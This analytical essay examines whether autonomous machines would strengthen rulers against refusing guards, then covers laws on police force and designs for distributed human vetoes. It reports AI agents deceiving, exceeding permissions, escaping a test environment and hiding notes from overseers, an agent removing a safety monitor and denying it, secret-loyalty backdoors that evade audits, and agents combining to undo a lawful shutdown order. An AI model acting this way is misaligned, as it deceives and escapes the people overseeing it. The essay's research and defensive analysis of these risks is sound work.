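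In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, a few weeks before it was due. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that the model used apps without permission.

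A more serious case arose when the AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no real-world harm and said the test conditions were unlike the model's commercial use, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

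Anthropic found two recurring problems when it investigated incidents of this kind. Claude took harmful actions while narrowly pursuing a task, and it tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. An armed robot that made the second mistake might treat a real crowd as part of an exercise.

The agents mostly broke rules when doing so helped them finish a task, whereas the soldiers who moved slowly through South Korea's parliament in 2024 were reluctant because of what they had been told to do. A robot with the agents' fault might use more force than its ruler wanted. It would endanger the ruler without giving protesters the protection that a reluctant human guard sometimes provides.

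### Persuasion and capture

A plotter cannot bribe a robot but can still bribe its operators and engineers, so the ruler still faces a version of the guardianship dilemma. People can also talk some AI systems into breaking their rules. In a public competition held by Gray Swan in November 2026, participants tried this on 24 models and succeeded in 0.3 per cent of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4 per cent against the least resistant.

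Even with a 0.3 per cent chance of success per attempt, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A human guard would remember the first few approaches and probably report them, but an AI system may start each conversation afresh, so somebody has to watch for repeated attempts. A police robot that accepted orders only over a secure link would be much harder to reach than a public chatbot, but it would still have to listen to the people around it to do much beyond using force.

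### Copies that fail together

Suppose a ruler has 1,000 human guards, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing him on a given night. About ten will fail, and the chance that even 50 do is negligible. Now suppose he has 1,000 copies of one machine, with a 1 per cent chance each night that something will trigger a fault they all share. The average number of failures is still ten a night, but he loses the whole force about one night in 100 and no machines on the rest.

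Human failures are also linked, since one unit's defection encourages the next. But a ruler can see the first defections and respond by punishing the defectors, sending other troops, offering concessions or fleeing. Marcos had three days between Enrile's revolt and his own flight from the Philippines. A fault in a model shared by many machines might give a ruler no warning, and years of perfect obedience would not rule it out.

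Copies can also cooperate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI staff, the agents had worked together for months and left each other notes on a message board the company did not know about. OpenAI had closely monitored only its highest-risk work, and has since expanded its monitoring. The agents were not trying to overthrow anyone, but a company with more AI expertise than almost any army did not notice that they were cooperating.

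A ruler could reduce the danger by buying different models from different companies. If he used three, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious fault, the chance that all three failed would be one in a million. But the chance that at least one failed would rise to about 3 per cent, and one might be enough for a coup. Davidson argues in the AXRP interview that plotters could succeed with 10 per cent of the machines if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Engineers might well design machines to do nothing when they are unsure whom to obey, because that seems the safest choice.

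### Looking for hidden loyalties

Machines are easier to test than soldiers in one important way. Engineers can run a robot's software through a simulated massacre as often as they like, while a general cannot stage one to find out which of his men would refuse. If the software obeys all of 3,000 randomly chosen test orders, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it would disobey fewer than one in 1,000 orders of the same kind. They can also inspect its training data and record everything it does. OpenAI reported that it monitored GPT-6 Astra agents' full course of work, including their written reasoning, and required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that testing can catch a badly behaved model before release.

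A hidden loyalty is harder to catch because it may appear only in situations the testers did not think to include. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents", language models with hidden behaviours that remained after standard safety training. In another experiment the following year, auditors worked out a model's hidden goal after finding the training data that had implanted it.

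Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small models to secretly favour one politician in certain circumstances and behave normally otherwise. Auditors who could only question the models failed to find the loyalty unless they knew who the politician was, and even then they usually missed it. Searching the training data worked much better. A government that builds its own AI could do this, but one that buys finished robots abroad may never see the data.

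These models were far weaker than the best current ones, and their loyalty affected only what they told users. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judged that AI did not yet have the intelligence, awareness of its situation or independence to scheme for a hidden master, but might soon have them. Simpler tampering, in which a particular phrase triggers harmful behaviour, was already possible.

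The essay on secret loyalties gives several reasons why a planted loyalty may be easier to find than a goal that arose by accident. Someone had to interfere with the AI's training, which may have left traces in the records. Only a limited number of people could plausibly benefit, so auditors can check for loyalty to each of them. The AI also has to recognise its master, so investigators can pose as him. However, a plotter who knows which tests the auditors will use can prepare for them.

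A machine may develop loyalties that nobody intended. xAI's model Grok looked up the views of Elon Musk, the company's founder, before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that xAI called the behaviour unintended and said it came from the model's knowledge of its own origins. This was embarrassing in a chatbot, but an accidental preference for the manufacturer's owner in a robot police force would worry any ruler, who would have trouble proving that it was accidental.

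Inspection may also be getting harder. Companies often use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. A ruler who relied on such monitoring would also need to know that the monitoring system was loyal.

### Updates and drift

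A soldier's loyalty can fade over years of missed pay or change in an afternoon when he sees his neighbours in a crowd. A machine's software stays the same until somebody changes it, and the change can reach every machine within hours. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, came out less than two months after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI and Gray Swan ran different tests, so the size of the improvement is unclear, but versions with nearly the same name can evidently behave very differently.

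MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposal for permanent loyalty, which is to replace an AI workforce with fresh copies of one loyal model, would avoid this problem because the model would never change. But enemies would have years to study its weaknesses, and it might not handle new weapons, laws or forms of protest. If a ruler instead updated the model four times a year, and each update had a 1 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault that testing missed, the chance of at least one such fault within twenty years would be 55 per cent.

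### Whether AI would make autocrats less secure

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025) argues that AI could weaken every kind of government, whereas most writers on this subject fear that it will strengthen dictators. Law sorts conduct into legal and illegal, but Veitch thinks neither label fits the decisions of autonomous AI, because the AI is not a legal person and punishment cannot influence it. States adopt it to save money and compete, and then find that they depend on something they cannot hold to account. Veitch considers authoritarian states "just as vulnerable", and compares this to their inability to stop pollution from blowing across their borders.

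This argument is weaker for dictators than Veitch suggests. A dictator does not control his guards mainly through law, so it hardly matters to him whether a court could convict a robot. He can switch a robot off or threaten the people who made it. Courts can also hold those people responsible, as they do when other dangerous products cause harm. Veitch is more convincing on dependence. A ruler who has dismissed his soldiers and police cannot switch off his machines without leaving himself undefended, and he may not discover that they are unreliable until the people who could have replaced them have gone.

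People who plot to seize power with AI face a similar danger. The essay on secret loyalties points out that a plotter has to give the AI exactly the loyalty he wants, which may be very hard. He could hand power to machines that seem loyal but are pursuing some other goal. Forethought likewise thinks a coup using such machines might succeed at first, until the machines took power themselves. This might deter a cautious plotter, but the essay suggests that many plotters would probably accept a 90 per cent risk of losing control to AI in return for a 10 per cent chance of a loyal superintelligence.

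The public would gain little from a dictator's insecurity if his replacement were a hacker, a company executive or the machines themselves.

### From software agents to armed machines

Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns language models that write code or use computers, and most armed machines are much simpler. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia carried software to recognise certain kinds of object. A drone with such software can hit the wrong target, but it does not understand orders or masters and could not plan a deception. The cheating rates in Gray Swan's table are therefore almost no evidence about how today's drones would behave.

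Cheating rates on office tasks are more relevant to the machines a ruler would need to replace police officers. A robot that can arrest people, interpret vague orders and deal with surprises would probably need general-purpose AI, perhaps trained similarly to current agents. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a warning that such cheating is a sign of worse trouble when the stakes are higher. Anthropic research from August 2026, mentioned by InternetUA, gives this some support, since models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But nobody has shown that a model's cheating rate on office tasks predicts how it would use a weapon.

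Shared faults are a risk with both simple and advanced machines, because a drone fleet can run identical software whether or not that software can reason. Tampering is also a risk with both. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attacker could make autonomous weapons spare targets that carry a particular marking, which would not require the weapons to have anything like loyalty.

Armed machines also leave less time to correct a mistake. The agent that tried to insert malicious code needed a maintainer's approval and did not get it, but an autonomous weapon can kill someone before anyone reviews its decision.

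## Laws on the use of force by machines inside a country

Soldiers at war may lawfully kill an enemy fighter who poses no immediate danger, even one who is asleep, but police may not do that to a rioter or a suspected murderer. Human rights law governs the use of force outside armed conflict, and it protects the person an officer is aiming at as well as bystanders. It also applies to soldiers when a government sends them to do police work.

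### What the law demands of police

The laws of war and the laws on policing both require force to be proportionate, but the test is different. In war, a commander must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack. Police must weigh the harm they would do to a person against the danger that person poses.

The fullest statement of the police rules is the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which a UN congress adopted in 1990. Officers must try nonviolent means first, and may use force only when these fail or would clearly fail. They may fire at someone only to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or in a few similarly grave cases. They may kill on purpose only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". They should avoid force against a crowd that is peaceful but breaking the law,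 or keep it to a minimum. A public emergency does not suspend these rules, and a government may not punish an officer for refusing an order that breaks them.

The principles are not a treaty, but courts use them to interpret treaties that ban arbitrary killing. American constitutional law is looser. The Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that police may not shoot a fleeing suspect who poses no serious threat. It ruled in 1989 that courts should judge force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, but neither ruling requires police to use deadly force only as a last resort.

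A government might try to avoid the rules for police by calling its opponents an enemy army. Under international law, riots and isolated violence are not armed conflict, whatever a government calls them. Governments sometimes apply the term too broadly anyway. In 2025 the Trump administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, and used this to justify killing people on boats it suspected of smuggling.

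### Whether a machine could comply

The best argument for police robots is that they don't have to protect their own lives. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could behave better than soldiers in war because they would not shoot out of fear, and the point is stronger for police. An officer who sees a man reach into his jacket may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A robot could wait until it was clear whether he was holding a gun or a phone. If robots killed fewer innocent people than officers do, more innocent people would die under a ban.

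Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, argued that a person must decide on each use of deadly force. The law requires a judgment about one individual at one moment, which a programmer cannot make months in advance. Heyns also thought that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity, even if the machine never makes a mistake.

However, a machine is likely to make mistakes in a crowd. Suppose ten people in a crowd of 100,000 are about to start shooting, and a machine flags 99 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag about ten attackers and 100 innocent people, so more than 90 per cent of its targets would be innocent.

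Today's machines have a simpler problem with the last-resort rule, because a robot that can shoot a suspect but not handcuff him cannot try milder methods first, as officers must. It also could not lawfully kill someone to save itself, because it is only property. A police force that obeyed the law could therefore use deadly robots only to protect other people, and those robots might well use less force than officers do. A ruler who wanted machines because his police might refuse to shoot would have no reason to program them to follow these limits.

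In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, concluded that police must never use fully autonomous weapons that can kill people at an assembly without meaningful human intervention. This is the clearest international rule on the subject, but it is an interpretation of the treaty, and the committee cannot enforce it.

### What the Pentagon means by human judgment

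The main American policy on armed machines, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers both lethal and non-lethal weapons, and nothing in it limits it to operations abroad. But it binds only the Defense Department, so it does not apply to city police or immigration agents. It also leaves out unarmed machines, such as a drone that finds protesters for soldiers to arrest.

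The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "human judgment" requires broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. A commander might satisfy this requirement by deciding once that a group of drones could choose its own targets in a certain area for a certain time. The US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the situation.

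The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires three senior officials to approve most new systems before development and again before use. Some defensive systems that fire at objects, such as incoming missiles, are exempt if an operator supervises them. Autonomous weapons for use against people would need these approvals but are not banned. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

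Because American policy permits such weapons, Anthropic had to rely on its contract to keep Claude out of them.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth, concerned that a hurried revision might shorten testing or reduce the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, and the government had not published a new version by the end of that month, according to the Xinhua report *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026).

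Congress may put some of these rules into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it more specific. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival Democratic bills.

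### Soldiers, police and drones at home

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the American armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress has authorised it. The act restricts who may do police work and does not mention weapons. Soldiers who flew armed drones over a protest to enforce a curfew would probably break it, but police could fly the same drones without doing so. The act also does not cover National Guard troops under a governor's command. Other statutes let the military lend equipment to the police, so it could lend them an automated force without any soldier joining a police operation.

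In September 2025 a federal judge found that troops in Los Angeles had broken the Posse Comitatus Act by controlling crowds and blocking traffic, though an appeals court put the order on hold. Criminal prosecutions under the act have been extremely rare, and nobody appears to have been convicted under it.

The Insurrection Act is the largest exception. It lets the president send troops when a state asks for help, or without the state's consent when rebellion or unlawful assemblies make it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. The president must first order the crowd to disperse. Presidents used the act to protect Black students during school desegregation and to respond to the Los Angeles riots of 1992. The act does not limit the use of autonomous weapons, although the constitutional limits on shooting people still apply.

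State laws are more specific about machines. North Dakota's 2015 law forbids police to use drones armed with lethal weapons. The original bill would have banned all weapons on police drones, but legislators narrowed it after police lobbied them, so the law does not forbid tear gas or stun guns. News reports described North Dakota as the first state to legalise armed police drones. A 2023 Illinois law bans both lethal and non-lethal weapons on police drones. Neither law covers ground robots.

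In 2022 San Francisco considered whether to let police use robots to kill, because a new California law required cities to approve their police forces' military equipment. On 29 November the Board of Supervisors voted eight to three to allow remote-controlled robots carrying explosives. Police could use them to kill only when lives were in imminent danger and other methods had failed or would fail, and one of a few senior officers had to approve. Despite these limits, the board reversed itself after a week of protest and banned the practice for the time being.

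A bill introduced in Massachusetts in 2023, supported by the robot maker Boston Dynamics, proposed a general ban on mounting weapons on robots and drones, with exceptions for the military and bomb disposal.

### The European Union's exemptions

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers the police but exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same crowd-monitoring software to a police force and an army therefore has duties under the Act only for the sale to the police. A government might try to use the exemption by putting its riot forces under the defence ministry or describing protests as a security threat, although courts could examine whether the purpose was really defence or national security.

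The act's strictest rule for police limits live facial recognition in public places to a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Police need approval from a court or an independent authority, but in an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours.

The act also requires that people supervising a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, ignore its output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But national or EU lawmakers can exempt police and border guards from the two-person check if they consider it disproportionate. The act's list of high-risk police uses includes assessing evidence and predicting reoffending, but not using force.

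### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In 2023 they told an expert group, the GGE on LAWS, to draft the elements of a possible agreement. The group's *Rolling text* (December 2025) described the weapons as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

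By the summer of 2026, the draft was fairly specific about what "human control and judgment" meant. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft required a responsible chain of command to oversee the weapon and users to limit its targets, area, running time and number of attacks. Only a person could change the weapon's mission, and someone had to be able to switch it off.

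American and Russian diplomats weakened the draft on the last day of the September session, according to Xinhua's summary of a Washington Post investigation. Each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting with the UN's cameras off. The diplomats removed requirements that people review AI-chosen targets before a strike and that the weapons be predictable and reliable. The final text still affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, but Türkiye stated that it does not understand this to mean constant direct human control, according to a UN transcript.

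The last-day changes also made the text even less relevant to police. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the draft referred to international law in general, but the final version refers only to the law of war. Even the draft would probably not have covered a crackdown on protesters, because the convention, as amended in 2001, excludes riots and other internal disturbances.

A treaty about war can leave police free to use weapons that soldiers may not. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it on crowds. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban might discourage companies from developing machines suited to attacking crowds, but it would bind police only if governments wrote it to cover them.

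Seventy parties to the convention, a majority, supported opening treaty negotiations before the review conference in November. When the conference ended on 21 November, the parties had agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but had not committed to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this outcome to American and Russian opposition. Governments could also negotiate through the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto and the talks could include policing. However, the countries that make the weapons might not sign the resulting treaty.

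### A rule that one human must approve

A law can require a person to approve each use of force without requiring that the person be someone who might refuse. If only one officer in ten would approve an order to fire on a peaceful crowd, a ruler who can ask 20 officers in turn has an 88 per cent chance of finding one who will. The US Justice Department similarly kept looking until a lawyer agreed to sign the request to drop the case against New York's mayor. If several independent people had to agree, a single refusal would do much more to stop the order.

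The person who approves the use of force may also have little time to think. People's hasty checks of Lavender's list in Gaza would have satisfied a rule that required only a human decision.

Governments can often change the rule as well, some much more easily than others.

| Rule | Who could relax it | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon can rewrite it, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior approvals for urgent military need | Congress must receive notice of changes and waivers, but has no automatic veto |
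| Posse Comitatus Act | Congress can amend it, and the president can invoke the Insurrection Act | Courts, though they usually give the president wide discretion |
| State drone laws | State legislatures | A public vote |
| San Francisco's ban | The Board of Supervisors | A public vote, and protests like those of 2022 |
| EU AI Act | EU legislators, and national ones for the two-person check | National and EU courts |
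| UN text of September 2026 | Any government can ignore it | Diplomatic pressure |

Even so, a weak approval rule creates a witness. Lieutenant General Kwak could testify about President Yoon's phone call because Yoon needed him to pass on the order to remove South Korea's lawmakers. If Yoon had sent the order to a machine, the main evidence might have been a log that his own government controlled.

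The rule can also make a particular person afraid of prosecution. Suppose an officer values the reward for approving an unlawful attack at 1 and a prison sentence at −10, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the ruler will lose power. If the next government would have a 20 per cent chance of convicting him, his expected loss is 0.6, which is less than the reward, so he approves. If a signed record raises the chance of conviction to 80 per cent, his expected loss is 2.4 and he refuses. But if he thinks the ruler has only a 5 per cent chance of losing power, his expected loss is 0.4 even with the record, so he approves.

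Approval rules should therefore work best in countries where leaders regularly lose elections and courts can obtain the records. They offer much less protection against a dictator who seems secure, and an elected leader can weaken them too. An American president, for example, can pardon an officer for any federal crime, including a violation of the Posse Comitatus Act.

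## Ways to keep many people able to stop automated force

A distributed human veto lets any one of several independent people, or some number of them together, stop a use of force. Human armies have a rough version that nobody designed, because soldiers can disobey. An automated force would have one only if somebody built it in, and a ruler might later want to remove it.

### Approval by several key-holders

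The simplest design requires a minimum number of people in a group, such as three out of five, to approve an order before the machines will carry it out. Engineers can enforce this by splitting a digital key into five parts, so that unlocking the weapons takes any three of them.

Suppose five officials hold the parts. Each has a 30 per cent chance of approving an abusive order, such as an attack on a peaceful crowd, and a 90 per cent chance of approving a legitimate one, such as stopping a gunman. In the first two columns of figures, the officials decide independently. In the last, three of the five are loyalists who approve whatever the ruler wants.

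| Approvals needed | Abusive order goes ahead | Legitimate order fails | Abusive order goes ahead with three loyalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 83% | Almost 0% | 100% |
| 2 of 5 | 47% | 0.05% | 100% |
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 0.9% | 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 8% | 51% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 41% | 9% |

Raising the requirement from one approval to three prevents most abuse and blocks almost no legitimate orders. Beyond three, the number of legitimate orders blocked for each abuse prevented rises quickly, especially since most orders are legitimate. If there are 100 legitimate orders for every abusive one, going from three approvals to four blocks about 55 more legitimate orders for each abuse it prevents. High thresholds therefore suit rare and grave decisions, such as using lethal weapons near a crowd, better than everyday policing.

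With three loyalists among the five, a three-approval rule gives no protection. The ruler may not even need loyalists. If he can replace anyone who refuses, he has to ask only ten people, on average, to collect three approvals. So who appoints the key-holders matters more than how many must agree. A judge, a state governor and an opposition legislator would be harder for him to bring under his control than three generals, though the same faked video could still mislead all of them.

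### What nuclear launch controls can teach

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons, starting with those in Europe, so that troops could not use them without a code from higher command. To launch land-based missiles, the two officers in a crew have to turn their keys together, and normally two of a squadron's five crews have to do so. These safeguards make it very hard for one officer to start a war.

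Nuclear launch procedures do much less to stop a president. He can order a launch without anyone's agreement, and the procedures mainly confirm that the order came from him. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, pointed out that two of the five crews are enough to launch the missiles, even if the other three refuse. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force later discharged him.

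An extra person can still affect whether force is used. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface. One crew member said that the captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo and that Vasily Arkhipov, an officer of equal rank who happened to be aboard, helped calm him down. Historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

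Nuclear controls are an imperfect model for police machines for two reasons. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so long procedures have caused little trouble in practice, but police use force every day, and such procedures would get in the way more often. Governments also designed nuclear controls mainly to guard against rogue officers, thieves and accidents. A ruler who copied them for his drones would protect himself from his operators, and the public would gain little.

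### Dividing command and suppliers

Forethought recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, but that amount is hard to determine. General Park took power in South Korea with less than 1 per cent of the army, so a limit of 10 per cent per commander would fail if the other commanders stood by. Those commanders would need standing instructions to resist, which would make a failed coup more likely to become a civil war.

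Dividing command also doesn't constrain a head of state who commands all the commanders. Someone outside that chain of command, such as a state governor, would have to control some of the machines. Governors command the American National Guard in peacetime, but a president can take control of it, as Trump did in California in 2025 against the governor's wishes.

Buying from several suppliers protects mainly against a hidden loyalty or a serious flaw in one company's model. But separate teams tend to make similar mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote software for an imaginary missile-defence system. In a million tests, different programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Another drawback is that a ruler with several suppliers can more easily drop one that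 refuses him, as the Pentagon showed when it replaced Claude.

### Authority that expires

From 1689, England's Parliament gave the Crown legal power to discipline its army for only about a year at a time, so a king who wanted to keep an army had to keep calling Parliament. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Engineers could similarly design armed machines to stop working unless they received a new signed permission every day or week.

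An opponent of the ruler can stop automated force by letting a permission expire, whereas an off switch requires him to act, possibly under armed threat. Most people refuse by failing to act, so expiring permissions suit them. The South Korean officers who stalled in December 2024 could delay the troops but not halt them. If the troops had needed a permission that expired, a long enough delay would have stopped them.

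Shorter permissions let people stop automated force sooner, but they must be renewed more often, and any renewal can fail. A weekly permission renewed just before a three-day crackdown would not expire in time to interrupt it, while a daily one would. If renewals succeed 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year is about 5 per cent with weekly renewals and 31 per cent with daily ones. An enemy could also jam the renewal signal to cause a shutdown.

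Legislators can also get into the habit of renewing emergency powers. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, French legislators extended a state of emergency six times, and it lasted almost two years.

### Minimum human staffing

A law could require a minimum number of people per machine, even if the machines could manage with fewer. Suppose a government replaces the guards at 10,000 posts with the $10,000 robots described earlier. Covering all shifts would take about 2,500 operators with one for every 20 posts, or 12,500 with one for every four. The stricter rule would raise the hourly cost of each post from $4.20 to $10.20, which is still about a third of the cost of a human guard.

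In return, the ruler would find it harder to staff the force with loyalists. If only one person in 13 or 14 passed three loyalty tests, he would need about 34,000 candidates under the looser rule and almost 170,000 under the stricter one.

A rule requiring extra human operators fails if the robots can act without them. Operators who only watch a screen could refuse to continue without stopping the robots, although they might still be useful as witnesses. For staffing to work as a veto, each robot would have to stop when its operator did.

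### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

The other designs rely on people to refuse orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents should refuse some too. They argue that agents in high-stakes settings, above all government, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, and should refuse orders that would break core parts of constitutional or criminal law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and warn that a government staffed by them would be much more prone to tyranny.

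Earlier legal scholars mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is out of date, because AI can now read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language and could consult a lawyer in hard cases. They want the law to place duties directly on AI agents without giving them the full rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this "legal actorship" without legal personhood.

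Courts could instead punish whoever deployed a lawless agent. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this a useful addition, but point out that it works least well against governments, where the danger is greatest, because legal immunities often protect them and their officials. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore call for proof before deployment that an agent will obey the law even when someone tells it not to. Testers could give the agent simulated unlawful orders, although they might miss a secret loyalty.

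Two leading AI companies have written related instructions for their own models. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, set out the values that Anthropic tries to train into Claude. Because AI could remove the check that comes from needing human enforcers, they ask Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that people seizing power have traditionally needed. They ask it to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

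Under its constitution, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check them, and whether they are acting openly. These tests do not depend on current law, because a ruler may change the law. The constitution forbids Claude outright from helping with the most flagrant power grabs and leaves other cases to its judgment.

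OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI (2025) had already ruled out using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic processes, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found these red lines unchanged. The new version puts more emphasis on obeying applicable laws. It also tells models not to get around a prohibition by delegating the task, and to support human attempts to correct them or shut them down.

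Neither document proves how a model will behave. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Claude's constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models. Anthropic says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution, and a model built for an army might be one of them.

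### Who would control the refusals

Even judges can take a long time to decide what is lawful, as they did with the troops in Los Angeles. A machine could avoid most such disputes by refusing only manifestly unlawful orders, which soldiers must also refuse, but it would still make mistakes. If one order in 1,000 were manifestly unlawful, and a machine refused 95 per cent of those and 1 per cent of lawful orders, more than nine in ten of its refusals would be wrong.

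Commanders would soon demand a way to override a machine's refusal, and whoever held the override could also use it to carry out an abusive order. A government could give the override to a judge on call or to several key-holders, so that a refusal would bring other people into the decision.

Armed forces have other reasons to be reluctant to use machines that can refuse orders. A refusal at the wrong moment could get soldiers killed, and an enemy might learn to provoke refusals, for instance by disguising fighters as civilians. The Pentagon rejected limits added by a private company, but its demand to use Claude for any lawful purpose is compatible in principle with a machine that refuses unlawful orders.

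That objection has some merit. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries for its models and trains them to respect those boundaries. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company does not want control of AI concentrated in the hands of a few. But a handful of companies now decide what the leading models will refuse. Joe Carlsmith, speaking personally at Yale Law School in March 2026, acknowledged that refusal by AI is a form of power, and that if AI did all the work, it might be able to shut down whole institutions just by refusing to work.

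Copies of one model will mostly respond to an order in the same way, so the "many hands" would also depend on a single training process. Carlsmith suggested that documents like the constitution might one day go through official democratic processes, which would at least give more people a say in that training.

A ruler can also retrain or replace the model. Claude's constitution allows Claude to refuse work but not to resist legitimate decisions to retrain it or shut it down. There is a good reason for this, since people could not correct a model with bad values if it resisted retraining. But it puts the model in much the same position as General Xu, who refused to lead his army into Beijing but did not try to stop it from going in. A model's refusal can delay a ruler, but not for long if he has another model ready.

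### Keeping a way to recover

A veto is of little use if the machines can start again afterwards. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) studies this problem in a simple model of a military computing system. In the model, civilian authorities have lawfully stopped a dangerous program. Five AI agents run the system around it, handling planning, scheduling, cyber defence, identity checks and restarting failed services.

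No agent can undo the stop order alone, but 10 of the 31 possible combinations of agents can. In one case, the scheduling agent marks the program as critical and makes a standby copy that the order does not cover, and the restart agent starts that copy. In another, the planning agent marks the program as critical and the cyber-defence agent flags the official who issued the order as missing from the command roster. That voids the order, and the restart agent restarts the program. Every step is within the agents' permissions, and the official record still shows the stop in force.

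The same happens with emergency powers. Four offices each approve one power, and none of these powers is dangerous alone. But 7 of the 16 possible combinations let the agents undo the stop, so each office could review its own decision carefully and still miss the danger.

With better monitoring and a separate login, the civilians can notice the restart and stop the program again, but the restart agent can start it once more, so they have to revoke that agent's power to restart the program before they halt it or at the same time. The identity agent can also extend emergency roles by itself, so Sahoo and Shenk want someone else to approve each renewal.

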